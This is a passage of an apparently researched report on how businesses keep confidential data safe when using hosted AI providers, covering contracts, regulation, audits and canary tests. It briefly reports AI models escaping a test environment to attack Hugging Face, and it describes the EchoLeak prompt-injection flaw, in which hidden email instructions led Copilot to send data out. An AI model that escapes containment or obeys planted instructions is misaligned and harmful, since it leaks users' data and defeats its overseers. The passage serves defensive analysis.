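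Apart from privacy, self-hosting lets a company avoid a hosted model's safety filters, which can block legitimate work. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, safety filters kept blocking them, because the logs of a real attack look like an attempt to plan one. According to Kohel's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, they finished the work with an open model on their own machines. The insurer's injury claims could also trigger a hosted model's filters.

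As a middle course, some developers license closed models, for a fee, to customers who run them on their own servers. The customer gets the developer's support and perhaps a better model, but the developer has to trust the customer not to copy the weights. This may be why the strongest models are rarely licensed this way.

### When the model itself sends data out

Preventing the provider from reading the files doesn't help if the insurer's own AI agent sends them to a stranger. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email while answering the employee's question, it could follow those instructions and send internal data out of the company. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected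 customers.

An insurer's claims department is an obvious target because it has to read documents from people who may be trying to cheat it. A fraudster could hide instructions in a repair invoice to make the AI agent pass on files. Encrypted memory would not prevent this, since the agent has permission to read the files. Running the model on the insurer's own servers would not prevent it either if the model can reach the internet.

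When OpenAI launched tools for connecting agents to private data, the software developer Willison wrote that customers need to be "very confident" that an attacker has no way to get the data out. Filters that look for hostile instructions help but can miss new wording. A simpler protection is to give an agent that reads claim files no way to contact outside addresses. The agent could still write summaries, but it could not look up a garage's website or email a claimant.

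### Cutting the connection

Running a model on an air-gapped machine, which has no connection to outside networks, keeps all the data used with it from the provider. 李 reports that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, has long run open models on air-gapped servers and also runs some outside developers' models on its own servers.

Isolating its data makes sense for Northrop Grumman because a leaked weapon design could help a foreign military for decades, and no sum in damages would undo that. The company already has guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, so the extra isolation costs it less than it would cost an insurer. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), calls air-gapped AI a "strategic necessity", and Palantir is putting Nvidia's Nemotron models into isolated systems for American government agencies.

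Staff have to carry each new model and security fix into an isolated system by hand, after checking that it contains nothing harmful, so the system tends to fall behind. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI*, warns that buying GPUs and installing an open model is not enough, because everything the AI relies on must sit inside the same secure boundary. Galpin-Swan's employer, DXC Technology, sells help with such projects, but the warning is plausible because modern software is often hard to install without internet access. An air gap also does not stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the data.

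A full air gap would be excessive for the insurer, because its claims staff exchange emails with garages, hospitals and claimants all day, and the originals of its files are already on connected computers. It could instead isolate just the few documents most useful to a competitor, such as its rules for spotting fraud.

Liu suggests a way to keep sensitive data in-house and still use the best models. A company would run an open model privately and give it access to everything. When a task was too hard, that model would write a narrow question for a stronger hosted one, leaving out whatever the hosted model did not need. The insurer's private model might read a whole claim and then ask only whether a certain injury usually takes six months to heal. The answer would be nearly as useful as one based on the full file. But the private model would have to judge correctly what is safe to reveal,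 and *OpenPcc* warns that agents with access to sensitive data can send it to the cloud by accident.

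## The case for legal duties in place of private bargaining

A company that can neither run its own model nor get a provider to change its terms has to accept whatever protection the provider offers. Dinneen and Vagle fear that many companies will be in this position. They warn of "replacement through knowledge acquisition", in which a provider learns a customer's business from the data the customer sends and then sells a competing product.

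Dinneen and Vagle start from the valuations of the leading AI developers, which are so high that only fast growth, and eventually large profits, could justify them. They expect developers to look for that growth in their customers' markets. They think software companies and law firms face the most risk, because what their staff type into a model is close to what the firm sells. One lawyer's prompts may reveal little, but a provider that linked the prompts of everyone at a firm could learn more about the firm than any single employee knows.

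A provider could take customers' data secretly, by breaking its contract or exploiting gaps in the wording, or it could demand the data openly. If its model were far better than any other, it could refuse access to customers that did not let it train on their data, and a customer whose competitors had already agreed would find it hard to refuse. Careful drafting does not help a customer that has to give up the contract's protections to get access. The extra data would then improve the model further and make the next demand harder to resist.

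The insurer's provider is unlikely to start selling insurance, because that would take capital and licences. It could more easily sell claims-handling software trained on the insurer's files, and the insurer's competitors would be the obvious buyers.

There is little evidence so far that this is happening. Dinneen and Vagle point out that new features in products such as ChatGPT are already replacing start-ups. This shows that developers do move into their customers' markets, but OpenAI could have learned what people wanted by looking at the start-ups' public products, without reading anyone's prompts. Dinneen and Vagle also accept that some expertise may never appear in prompts, and that competition could leave providers too weak to demand data. Providers do compete at present, and this helped customers win concessions on Anthropic's June rule.

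Dinneen and Vagle are wary of legislating early, which they compare to using wasp spray on a honeybee hive. Strict rules could hold back useful products, and some established companies may deserve to lose to a better competitor. But if lawmakers wait too long, a few developers could control much of the economy before any court intervened. They favour narrow measures now and would keep stronger ones in reserve.

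### What the law already requires

Four existing laws protect some customers even if they have no bargaining power.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the contract must contain | Can the provider limit what it owes the customer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 82 | Organisations that have a supplier process personal data | Use only on the customer's instructions, control over subprocessors, deletion or return of data, audits | The GDPR does not forbid it, but the limit does not bind the people whose data leaks |
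| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 30 | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU | Data protection, storage locations and termination rights; for critical functions, also full audit rights and an exit plan | Yes, because Article 30 has no rule on liability |
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their suppliers | Limits on use, reporting of breaches, return or destruction of data where feasible | Yes, because HIPAA leaves this to the parties |
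| EU Data Act, Article 13 | Businesses on which another business has imposed a term about data | Nothing, but unfair terms do not bind the weaker party | Not for deliberate acts or gross negligence, and other limits may be unfair |

Under the GDPR, a provider may process a customer's personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. A provider that trained its general model on claim files without permission would break the law as well as its contract, and become legally responsible for that use in its own right. The GDPR also gives customers a right to audit, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic put their audit clauses in documents about personal data. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies standard clauses, so small companies don't have to draft such terms themselves.

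Article 82 lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. If the insurer and its provider were both responsible for a leak, a claimant could recover the full amount from either. The insurer could then ask the provider for its share, but a liability cap in their contract might limit how much it recovers. The cap does not limit the claimants' compensation because they never signed that contract.

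The GDPR does not protect the insurer's rules for spotting fraud, because they are not personal data. But DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to protect the confidentiality of all data, personal or not.

If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 of DORA also requires that the customer, its appointed auditor and its regulator have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. An insurer in the EU that depended on a hosted model to handle claims would probably need these rights. Anthropic's standard addendum, which generally allows one audit a year on an agreed scope, would not be enough.

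In a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, someone called the word "unrestricted" very troublesome. Taken literally, it could let an insurer's auditor look through a bank's files on the same servers. But Article 30 lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights, and customers decide how often to audit according to the risk. This leaves room for joint audits and shared reports. For critical functions, however, the EU's detailed rules do not let a firm rely indefinitely on a supplier's certificates and reports alone.

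DORA also helps customers bargain. Every bank and insurer in the EU has to ask for the same terms, so a provider that refuses those terms gives up critical work for the whole industry instead of one customer.

In American health care, a hospital must sign a "business associate agreement" with any supplier that handles patients' data for it. Foley & Lardner explains that using such data for anything beyond treatment, payment or the hospital's own operations generally requires the patient's authorisation. An AI provider would need a strong argument that training a product for other customers falls within those purposes. If the commercial contract allows the provider to de-identify the data but the business associate agreement forbids it, the latter usually prevails.

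HIPAA gives the hospital less power to check the supplier, because the supplier must open its records to the government but not to the hospital. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. It may not cover the hypothetical insurer, since it applies to health insurers but not to motor or liability insurers, whose files also contain medical reports.

The EU Data Act comes closest to addressing unequal bargaining. Under Article 13, an unfair term about the use of data does not bind a business if the other party imposed it. The article presumes a term to be unfair if it lets the stronger party use the weaker party's data in a way that significantly harms that party's interests, especially if the data includes trade secrets. A provider that demanded the right to train on the insurer's files might therefore be unable to enforce it. Dinneen and Vagle expect little help from EU law, but they do not discuss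 Article 13.

A provider could reply that the data was part of the price, and Article 13 does not let courts decide whether a price was fair. The customer must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed. A small company that clicks "I agree" without asking for changes may have no protection, so it has good reason to request changes by email first and keep a record of the refusal. The article also presumes that a term which "inappropriately" limits liability is unfair, but it is unclear whether a cap of one year's fees would qualify.

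### Which suppliers financial regulators oversee

Financial regulators can also examine important suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 companies as critical to the financial sector. The list reproduced by PwC Legal includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable.

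Britain has a shorter list. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which three British regulators have overseen since July 13, 2026. British and EU regulators agreed in January to coordinate, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported.

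An insurer's choice of sales channel therefore affects who oversees its supplier. A designated company processes the insurer's files if it uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but not if it buys from Anthropic directly. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and is on neither list, although Microsoft is on both.

In the EU, the overseer can request information, inspect a supplier, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, caution that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

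These powers exist mainly to keep banks and insurers running. British oversight covers only the resilience of the suppliers' services, so regulators might never notice a provider that stayed online while secretly training on claim files. The EU's overseers also assess how a supplier protects the confidentiality of data, which is closer to what customers worry about. Under both systems, the insurer remains responsible for its own contract.

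### The American government as a buyer

The American government has written data terms for itself that few private customers could obtain. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, circulated drafts of an AI contract clause in January and March 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The GSA formally asked for comments in June.

The clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The formal rulemaking is still to come.

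The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and puts government data through it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts with a click. A provider therefore cannot weaken the government's protection by changing its online terms. The contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that run or develop the AI for this data.

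GSA also treats metadata more carefully than most commercial contracts do. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. If adapted for the insurer, this definition would cover a usage report showing that the insurer's staff had started looking for staged accidents, even if the report quoted no claim file. Under OpenAI's definitions, the same report might count as system data.

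GSA's June draft also barred contractors from using government data to train models or for commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup, which covers government contracting. Will does not mention any weakening or removal of that ban in an account of the later changes.

Even such a large buyer had to compromise. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft dropped an earlier demand to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". After more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA also exempted tools that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The final clause caps the decommissioning costs a contractor owes after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order.

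Private customers can copy GSA's wording, and a provider that already complies with it for the government would spend less to offer the same terms to others. But the insurer could not simply impose those terms the way GSA can, because GSA decides what goes into federal contracts.

### Why trade-secret and antitrust law help only in part

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If a provider misused the insurer's trade secrets, or threatened to, the insurer could ask a court to stop it. Dinneen and Vagle warn that sharing a secret without an express duty of confidentiality can destroy its status as a trade secret. Anthropic's business terms include such a duty, so the danger is greatest when an employee uses a personal account.

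The insurer must also identify the secret precisely. A written rule that flags any garage named in more than five injury claims a year might qualify. A model's improved ability to judge claims after training on 400,000 files probably would not, because the insurer could not point to the particular information the provider had taken. Much of a company's expertise is ordinary knowledge that is valuable because staff apply it well, and trade-secret law does not protect that. Dinneen and Vagle think that even if the insurer won, a court would be unlikely to order the deletion of a whole model, though it might award royalties.

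American antitrust law offers even less protection. The Sherman Act, the main federal statute, restricts how a company may exclude its rivals but not how hard it may bargain with its customers. When a provider first demanded the insurer's data, the two would not be competitors, so the insurer would have no case. If the provider later sold claims software to other insurers, its entry into that market would normally increase competition. The insurer would have a plausible case only if the provider came dangerously close to monopolising the market.

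European competition law treats exploiting customers as an offence. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used private data from independent sellers to compete with them, which is close to what AI customers fear. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU then wrote the commitment into its Digital Markets Act. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that this will help AI customers, because the act's list of services leaves out AI, investigations take years, and companies often keep such promises only in part. But the list includes cloud computing, so the rule might still protect customers who buy a model through a designated cloud service.

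### Four proposals

Dinneen and Vagle propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from antitrust claims when they tell each other which data terms they have negotiated. At present, only the provider can compare those terms. They cite the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which helped American semiconductor companies do research together. That law reduced the legal risk but did not remove it. Courts still weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and a registered venture that loses pays actual damages instead of triple damages.

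A safe harbour would have almost no drawbacks, but it might not achieve much. Companies that compare audit clauses without sharing prices already run little antitrust risk, as the jointly written buyers' toolkit suggests. Confidentiality clauses in their own contracts are more likely to stop customers from revealing the terms they obtained, and a safe harbour would have to override those clauses to make a difference.

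Disclosure of training data would help with a more serious problem, which is that only the provider knows what data it has used. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training for regulators and publish a summary, and California has a disclosure law. Developers must state in the EU's official summary template whether they trained on users' prompts. But a developer that trains on consumers' chats with their permission has to answer yes, so the insurer cannot tell from that answer whether the developer also trained on business data.

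A separate question about business customers would be easy to add. A provider that lied in its answer would deceive a regulator as well as break a private contract, and more people inside the company would have to take part in the lie or notice it. The question would need to cover the use of customers' data in test sets and misuse classifiers as well as in training. Otherwise, a provider could answer truthfully while using the data in other ways.

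The proposed duty not to misuse customers' data would do the most for companies without bargaining power. It is modeled on an American rule that stops telephone companies from marketing other services using what they learn from carrying a customer's calls, unless the customer consents. The rule suits hosted AI because it protects metadata, such as whom a customer called and for how long. Applied to AI, it would bar a provider from exploiting information derived from a customer's use without express consent. This should not hold back much innovation, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised most of what the duty would require.

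The exception for consent is a serious weakness. A dominant provider could require consent in its standard terms, and the customers who most needed the duty would lose its protection. Lawmakers would have to forbid providers from requiring consent for access to a model. The telephone rule also lets carriers use some combined data about groups of customers. If lawmakers copied that exception, a provider could still learn from its records that insurers were turning to AI to detect fraud.

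An American version might also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that telephone companies get customers' consent in advance, because it restricted the companies' freedom of speech. Another court upheld a narrower version ten years later, so the challenge might fail.

Statutory damages would let customers collect a sum set by law without proving their loss. Congress already requires contractors that handle sensitive veterans' data to agree to fixed damages for a breach, and California allows limited statutory damages per consumer. Dinneen and Vagle suggest punitive damages for misuse of shared data, or a fixed sum for each violation under state trade-secret laws.

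The effect would depend on what counts as one violation. At $1,000 per customer, a large provider would hardly notice the cost, but at $1,000 per file it would owe $400 million for the insurer's archive alone. If the law counted requests, an agent that read every file 20 times could create eight million violations and a bill of $8 billion. Such sums make sense only for deliberate misuse, because otherwise an engineer's mistake could bankrupt the provider. Like fixed damages in a contract, they also do little to deter a breach that nobody is likely to discover.

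## Can a customer find out that its data was misused?

A customer that suspects its provider of using its data can start by asking the provider, but the answer may be inconclusive, as some mathematicians found in September 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes allegation

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It said the model had proved that the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems in a private collaboration. They used several AI tools and put all their drafts into one of them, OpenAI's programming assistant Codex.

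In a public statement, Buckmaster describes two calls with OpenAI staff on September 6. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. The staff replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI had solved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on that version and thought a model was unlikely to arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone.

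Buckmaster accuses nobody in his statement and says he does not know whether OpenAI used the two mathematicians' data. But Fortune's *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two had accused OpenAI of combing through their logs to steal their work.

OpenAI replied in the announcement itself, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But the company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. These statements can both be true, because an agent can solve a problem without opening anyone's chats even if earlier training on those chats made it better at the task.

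It is unclear what "de-identified data" includes. 李 reported that Mark Chen spoke of improving models with metadata. *Your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog post, gives a different version of the remark, in which Chen says that OpenAI, like every developer of language models, uses feedback and de-identified data. Metadata might show only when Buckmaster was working, while a de-identified draft could contain the whole argument with the author's name removed.

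OpenAI might also have been entitled to train on the drafts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on content from individuals' ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but does not train on enterprise customers' content unless they opt in. Buckmaster's statement mentions paying OpenAI a large bill from research funds but doesn't specify the type of account, so it is unclear which terms applied to the pair's drafts. If the drafts went through a personal account with training left on, using them would not have been a leak under the contract.

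The evidence that the drafts influenced the proof is thin. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI says that it gave every official version of the problem to different groups of agents. Two of the four versions allow an outside force, so its agents didn't need a tip to try one. On a related problem, the Euler equations, the pair proved a result with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved one without it.

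The timing doesn't settle whether the pair's work reached OpenAI's new model. They made their breakthrough on August 15, and OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and was still training it when it attempted the problem. The pair's latest sessions could have reached the model only if OpenAI had processed them quickly, but they had been putting drafts into Codex for months before that. OpenAI started work on the problem on September 1 after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about the pair. The rumour explains the timing of OpenAI's attempt but is not evidence about what was in the training data.

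Outsiders can check the proof, because OpenAI published it along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI also offered to show the pair its prompts, which would reveal what its staff asked the model to do, but not what data the model had learned from. Outsiders could not examine that data using anything OpenAI published, and they could not test the model because it was not on sale.

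Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had the same difficulty a month earlier. OpenAI's models had solved a problem close to one that Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while solving the problem. One replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom thinks this answered only the question about direct access, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

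This case also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gabor Kun. Thom had turned off training on their chats on June 29, but this did not cover earlier chats, and users cannot check that the setting works. Thom also argues that de-identification can remove a name but not a mathematical idea, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising a report in The Verge.

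A regulator can find out more than a customer can. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated OpenAI's training data and concluded that the company had at first collected too much personal information from public websites and licensed sources. That finding did not concern customers' files, and a privacy regulator would have little reason to look for non-personal material such as a theorem or a fraud rule.

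### What a SOC 2 report tests

The insurer has business terms, so it can ask for more than a one-line email. It usually starts with the provider's SOC 2 report, which covers the provider's controls. These are routines meant to prevent or catch problems, such as requiring a manager to approve each request to open stored prompts. The provider describes its own system and controls, and an auditor judges them against published criteria. The report always covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so the insurer should check whether they are included.

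For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is more useful because the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. When people carry out a control many times, the auditor normally examines a sample. If a provider handled 5,000 access requests in a year and one was improper, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have a 0.5 percent chance of seeing it.

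A bigger sample would not help much if the provider itself had decided to misuse the data. Suppose a manager approved a request to copy claim files into a training set. The auditor might sample that request, see the approval, and record that the control had worked. The test does not show whether a file entered a training set unless the provider has made its no-training promise a control and the auditor has tested it.

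The report may also leave out subprocessors, which have their own reports, and it covers only a period that ends on a fixed date. If that period ended in March, a customer reading the report in November learns nothing about the summer.

The yearly report that Palantir offers British public bodies is a SOC 2 Type 2 report with the same limits. Under Palantir's terms, the report is confidential and customers may not run penetration tests without permission. Palantir defines customer data broadly, including transformed versions of the data and the customer's "business logic", but a SOC 2 report would not normally show whether Palantir had misused that logic.

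### The records that would answer the question

To find out whether a provider had trained on the insurer's claim files, an auditor would have to follow the data from the servers that receive requests to the training runs. The auditor would rely mainly on four kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show about a claim file | How the auditor could still miss something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data manifest, which lists every dataset used in a training run | Whether any dataset in the run came from business customers | The list omits a dataset, or gives it a harmless name |
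| Provenance records, which trace each dataset to its source | Whether "synthetic" or anonymised examples began as claim files | Nobody recorded one of the steps |
| Access logs | Which employees and programs opened or copied the stored requests | Someone copied the data before logging began |
| Deletion logs | Whether the file still existed when training started | The deletion system did not know about a second copy |

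No single record is enough to show whether customer data was misused. A manifest might list a dataset called "insurance reasoning, version 3", which sounds like something the provider bought or wrote. Provenance records could show that a program generated it from customers' requests, and the access logs should then show the same program reading those requests. If the logs show the reading but the provenance records list no customer data, the auditor has a discrepancy to ask about.

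An auditor could also search the training data directly. The insurer would supply distinctive phrases or policy numbers from 200 files, and the auditor would look for them without showing the insurer anything else in the dataset. This would catch ordinary copying but miss files that the provider had paraphrased first, so the provenance records are still needed.

The completeness of the records is the hardest thing to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes giving auditors access to training processes, staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its computing power. The computing records would help reveal a training run that someone left out of the manifest, because the run would still have used thousands of chips for days or weeks. A small job, such as training a misuse classifier, would be much harder to notice.

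Brundage and colleagues' scale of four "assurance levels" is mainly about whether AI companies are safe and secure, but it is useful here too. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. It recommends level 2, at which auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

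That is discouraging for a customer who suspects a provider of lying, but less so for one who suspects carelessness. An honest company will usually hand over accurate records and may be glad to learn that an engineer used the wrong dataset. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, but they do not appear to be overselling it, since they say that the most reliable kind does not exist yet.

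They also want auditors to monitor a company continuously, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For training data, one practical version would be for the auditor to confirm where the datasets came from before each large training run, while the provider could still remove one.

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

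These people are not necessarily protecting customers' data. METR's reports on Anthropic that autumn were about the speed of AI research and the risk from misaligned models, and OpenAI's four assessors are known for studying models' behavior and inner workings. Still, the arrangements weaken the objection that providers can never give outsiders access. If a provider can give six outsiders employee-like access to study AI research, it could probably let one accountant check where its training data came from.

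Every business customer wants to know whether data from business accounts entered any training run, so a joint audit could settle the question for all of them. If the audit showed that none had, few customers would need to ask about their own files.

### Asking the model whether it recognises a text

A customer who cannot see the records might look for evidence in the model. The usual method, membership inference, looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and training on a passage tends to raise the probabilities of its tokens. If the model predicts a claim file unusually well, it may have been trained on that file.

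A model might also predict the file well because the file's wording is common. Claim reports are full of stock phrases, so a model trained on a million reports from other insurers would easily predict this insurer's reports too. The tester therefore needs to know how well the same model would predict the file if the provider had never trained on it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is so hard for a customer to prove this kind of misuse. For a test of whether a model was trained on a file to be credible, the tester has to show how often it would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. The direct way is to train the same model again without the disputed file, which no customer could do with a frontier model.

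Testers therefore tend to compare the disputed texts with texts that the model cannot have seen, often because they were written after it was trained. But texts written at different times also differ in other ways. If the insurer compared its 2024 claims with its 2026 claims, the older ones might score as more familiar merely because the model's training data included more about the cars and repair prices of 2024. The test would then show a convincing gap even if the provider had not trained the model on the insurer's claims.

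The signal may also be too weak to use. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models, with up to a billion parameters each, which gave them evidence that a customer lacks. Their method did detect membership. But in practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the right one less than 70 percent of the time, which is far too weak to prove anything about one file. Guessing would be right half the time.

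A test can correctly find that a model is familiar with a text without showing how the text got into its training data. Researchers used 13,962 excerpts from 34 O'Reilly programming books to estimate whether OpenAI's models had trained on them. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI might have trained its AI on stolen books* (2025), GPT-4o recognised significantly more of the paywalled text than older models did. The researchers acknowledged that their method was fallible and that OpenAI might have collected excerpts from what users pasted into ChatGPT. An insurer would face a similar problem, because a repair garage might have pasted the same report into its own account.

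Long verbatim copies are better evidence. If a model reproduced three paragraphs of an unpublished medical report word for word, coincidence would not be a plausible explanation. But models memorise only some of their training data, and providers try to stop them from reproducing it, so failing to extract the report would prove very little.

### A canary test, worked through

A customer can avoid the comparison problem by planting canaries in its data before sending it. A canary is a unique random string whose later appearance shows where the data went. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries as one of the sound ways to prove that a model was trained on particular data.

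Suppose the insurer makes a list of 1,000 codes, each a string of random words. It picks one at random, writes it into the notes of a fictitious claim and sends that claim to the provider along with real claims. It keeps the other 999 offline. When the provider releases a new model, the insurer measures the probability the model assigns to each code and ranks the codes by probability.

If the provider did not train on the claim, nothing connects the model to the code that the insurer happened to draw. That code is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so the chance that it comes in the top ten is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Now suppose the insurer does this with five separate lists and draws. If there was no training, the chance that all five planted codes reach the top ten of their lists is

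0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Even three or more out of five would happen by luck only about once in 100,000 attempts.

The unsent codes replace the second model that nobody can afford to train. Even a model that wasn't trained on any of the codes will rate some as more probable than others, perhaps because they contain more common words. The calculation is still valid because a random draw is no more likely to pick one of that model's ten highest-rated codes than one of any other ten.

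The figures depend on a few conditions:

- The insurer has to draw the codes at random and record the result in advance, for example by depositing a sealed copy with a law firm. Otherwise the provider could say that the insurer looked at the rankings and then picked the winners.
- The other codes must never reach the provider before the test. An employee who asks a hosted model to tidy up the list of 1,000 has ruined it.
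- The insurer must count all its attempts. If it tested one code on 20 unrelated models, it would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one top-ten result by luck.
- Each provider needs its own codes, and the insurer has to keep the fictitious claim away from everyone else. A high ranking shows that the code reached the training data, but a thief or a careless employee might have put it on the web, where the provider collected it innocently.

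The insurer could apply the same idea to real files. It would choose 1,000 claims at random, process them without the hosted model, and later compare them with 1,000 that it sent. Because the files were split at random, both groups should be about equally familiar to a model that trained on neither. Even an accuracy score of only 0.55 across the 2,000 files would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 tries. A signal that is useless for one file can therefore be strong evidence about an archive, provided the customer planned the comparison before sending the archive.

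### What the test needs, and what it misses

Ranking the codes requires the probabilities the model assigns to text the customer supplies. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, but providers of closed models often return only the reply or the probabilities of its tokens, not the probabilities of the customer's text. The insurer could type the first half of a code and see whether the model completes it, but this works only if the model has memorised the code very well.

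Testing also uses up the codes. To rank them through a hosted service, the insurer has to send all 1,000 to the provider, and a dishonest provider might then train on the whole list. To test the next model, the insurer would need codes that it had planted earlier but not yet tested.

A contract could get around the access problem by requiring the provider to let an independent auditor run the ranking on the provider's systems. The auditor would report only where the planted codes ranked, so the provider would not have to reveal its training data or model weights. The calculation would cost almost nothing. The provider could still have the auditor test the wrong model, although hardware attestation might help show which model was tested.

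Such a clause would be most useful for models that are not on sale. Even if Buckmaster and Alpöge had put canaries in their drafts, they could not have tested for them, because they could not query the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

A bigger weakness is that a model may train on a code without learning it well enough for anyone to detect. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. With longer sentences and many more repetitions, the accuracy score rose to 0.75. Larger models generally memorise more, but an insurer that planted each code only once would need a good deal of luck to detect it.

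The insurer could instead put the same code in hundreds of files. The 1 percent calculation would still hold, because the insurer would still have drawn the code at random. But developers usually remove duplicate passages from training data and may discard strings that look like gibberish, so the code could disappear while the claims around it stayed. A canary test can therefore give strong evidence of misuse if the planted codes rank highest, but the provider may have trained on the files even if they don't.

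A provider could also learn from the insurer's data without training a model on the original text. It could ask another model to turn 400,000 claims into a set of lessons about staged accidents. The lessons would leave out the random codes but keep the expertise that a rival insurer would pay for.

Canaries also cannot reveal uses of the files that don't involve training a model on them, such as writing test questions, deciding which model should handle which request, or summarising how insurers use AI. To find these uses, an auditor would have to check the access logs and ask why somebody had opened the files.

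The insurer can detect people who read stolen files more simply, by planting a fictitious claimant whose email address exists nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has read the file and used it. The insurer would first have to check that the file had not leaked from its own systems, so it is best to keep the only local copy offline. The address costs almost nothing and can expose a thief within days, but it won't detect an engineer at the provider who reads the claim to improve a product, because the engineer has no reason to write to the claimant.

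## Can the data be found and removed once the provider has it?

A company that catches its provider misusing its files will want every copy found and deleted. Software sellers, contract lawyers and courts all use the word "discovery" for finding data, but they mean different things by it.

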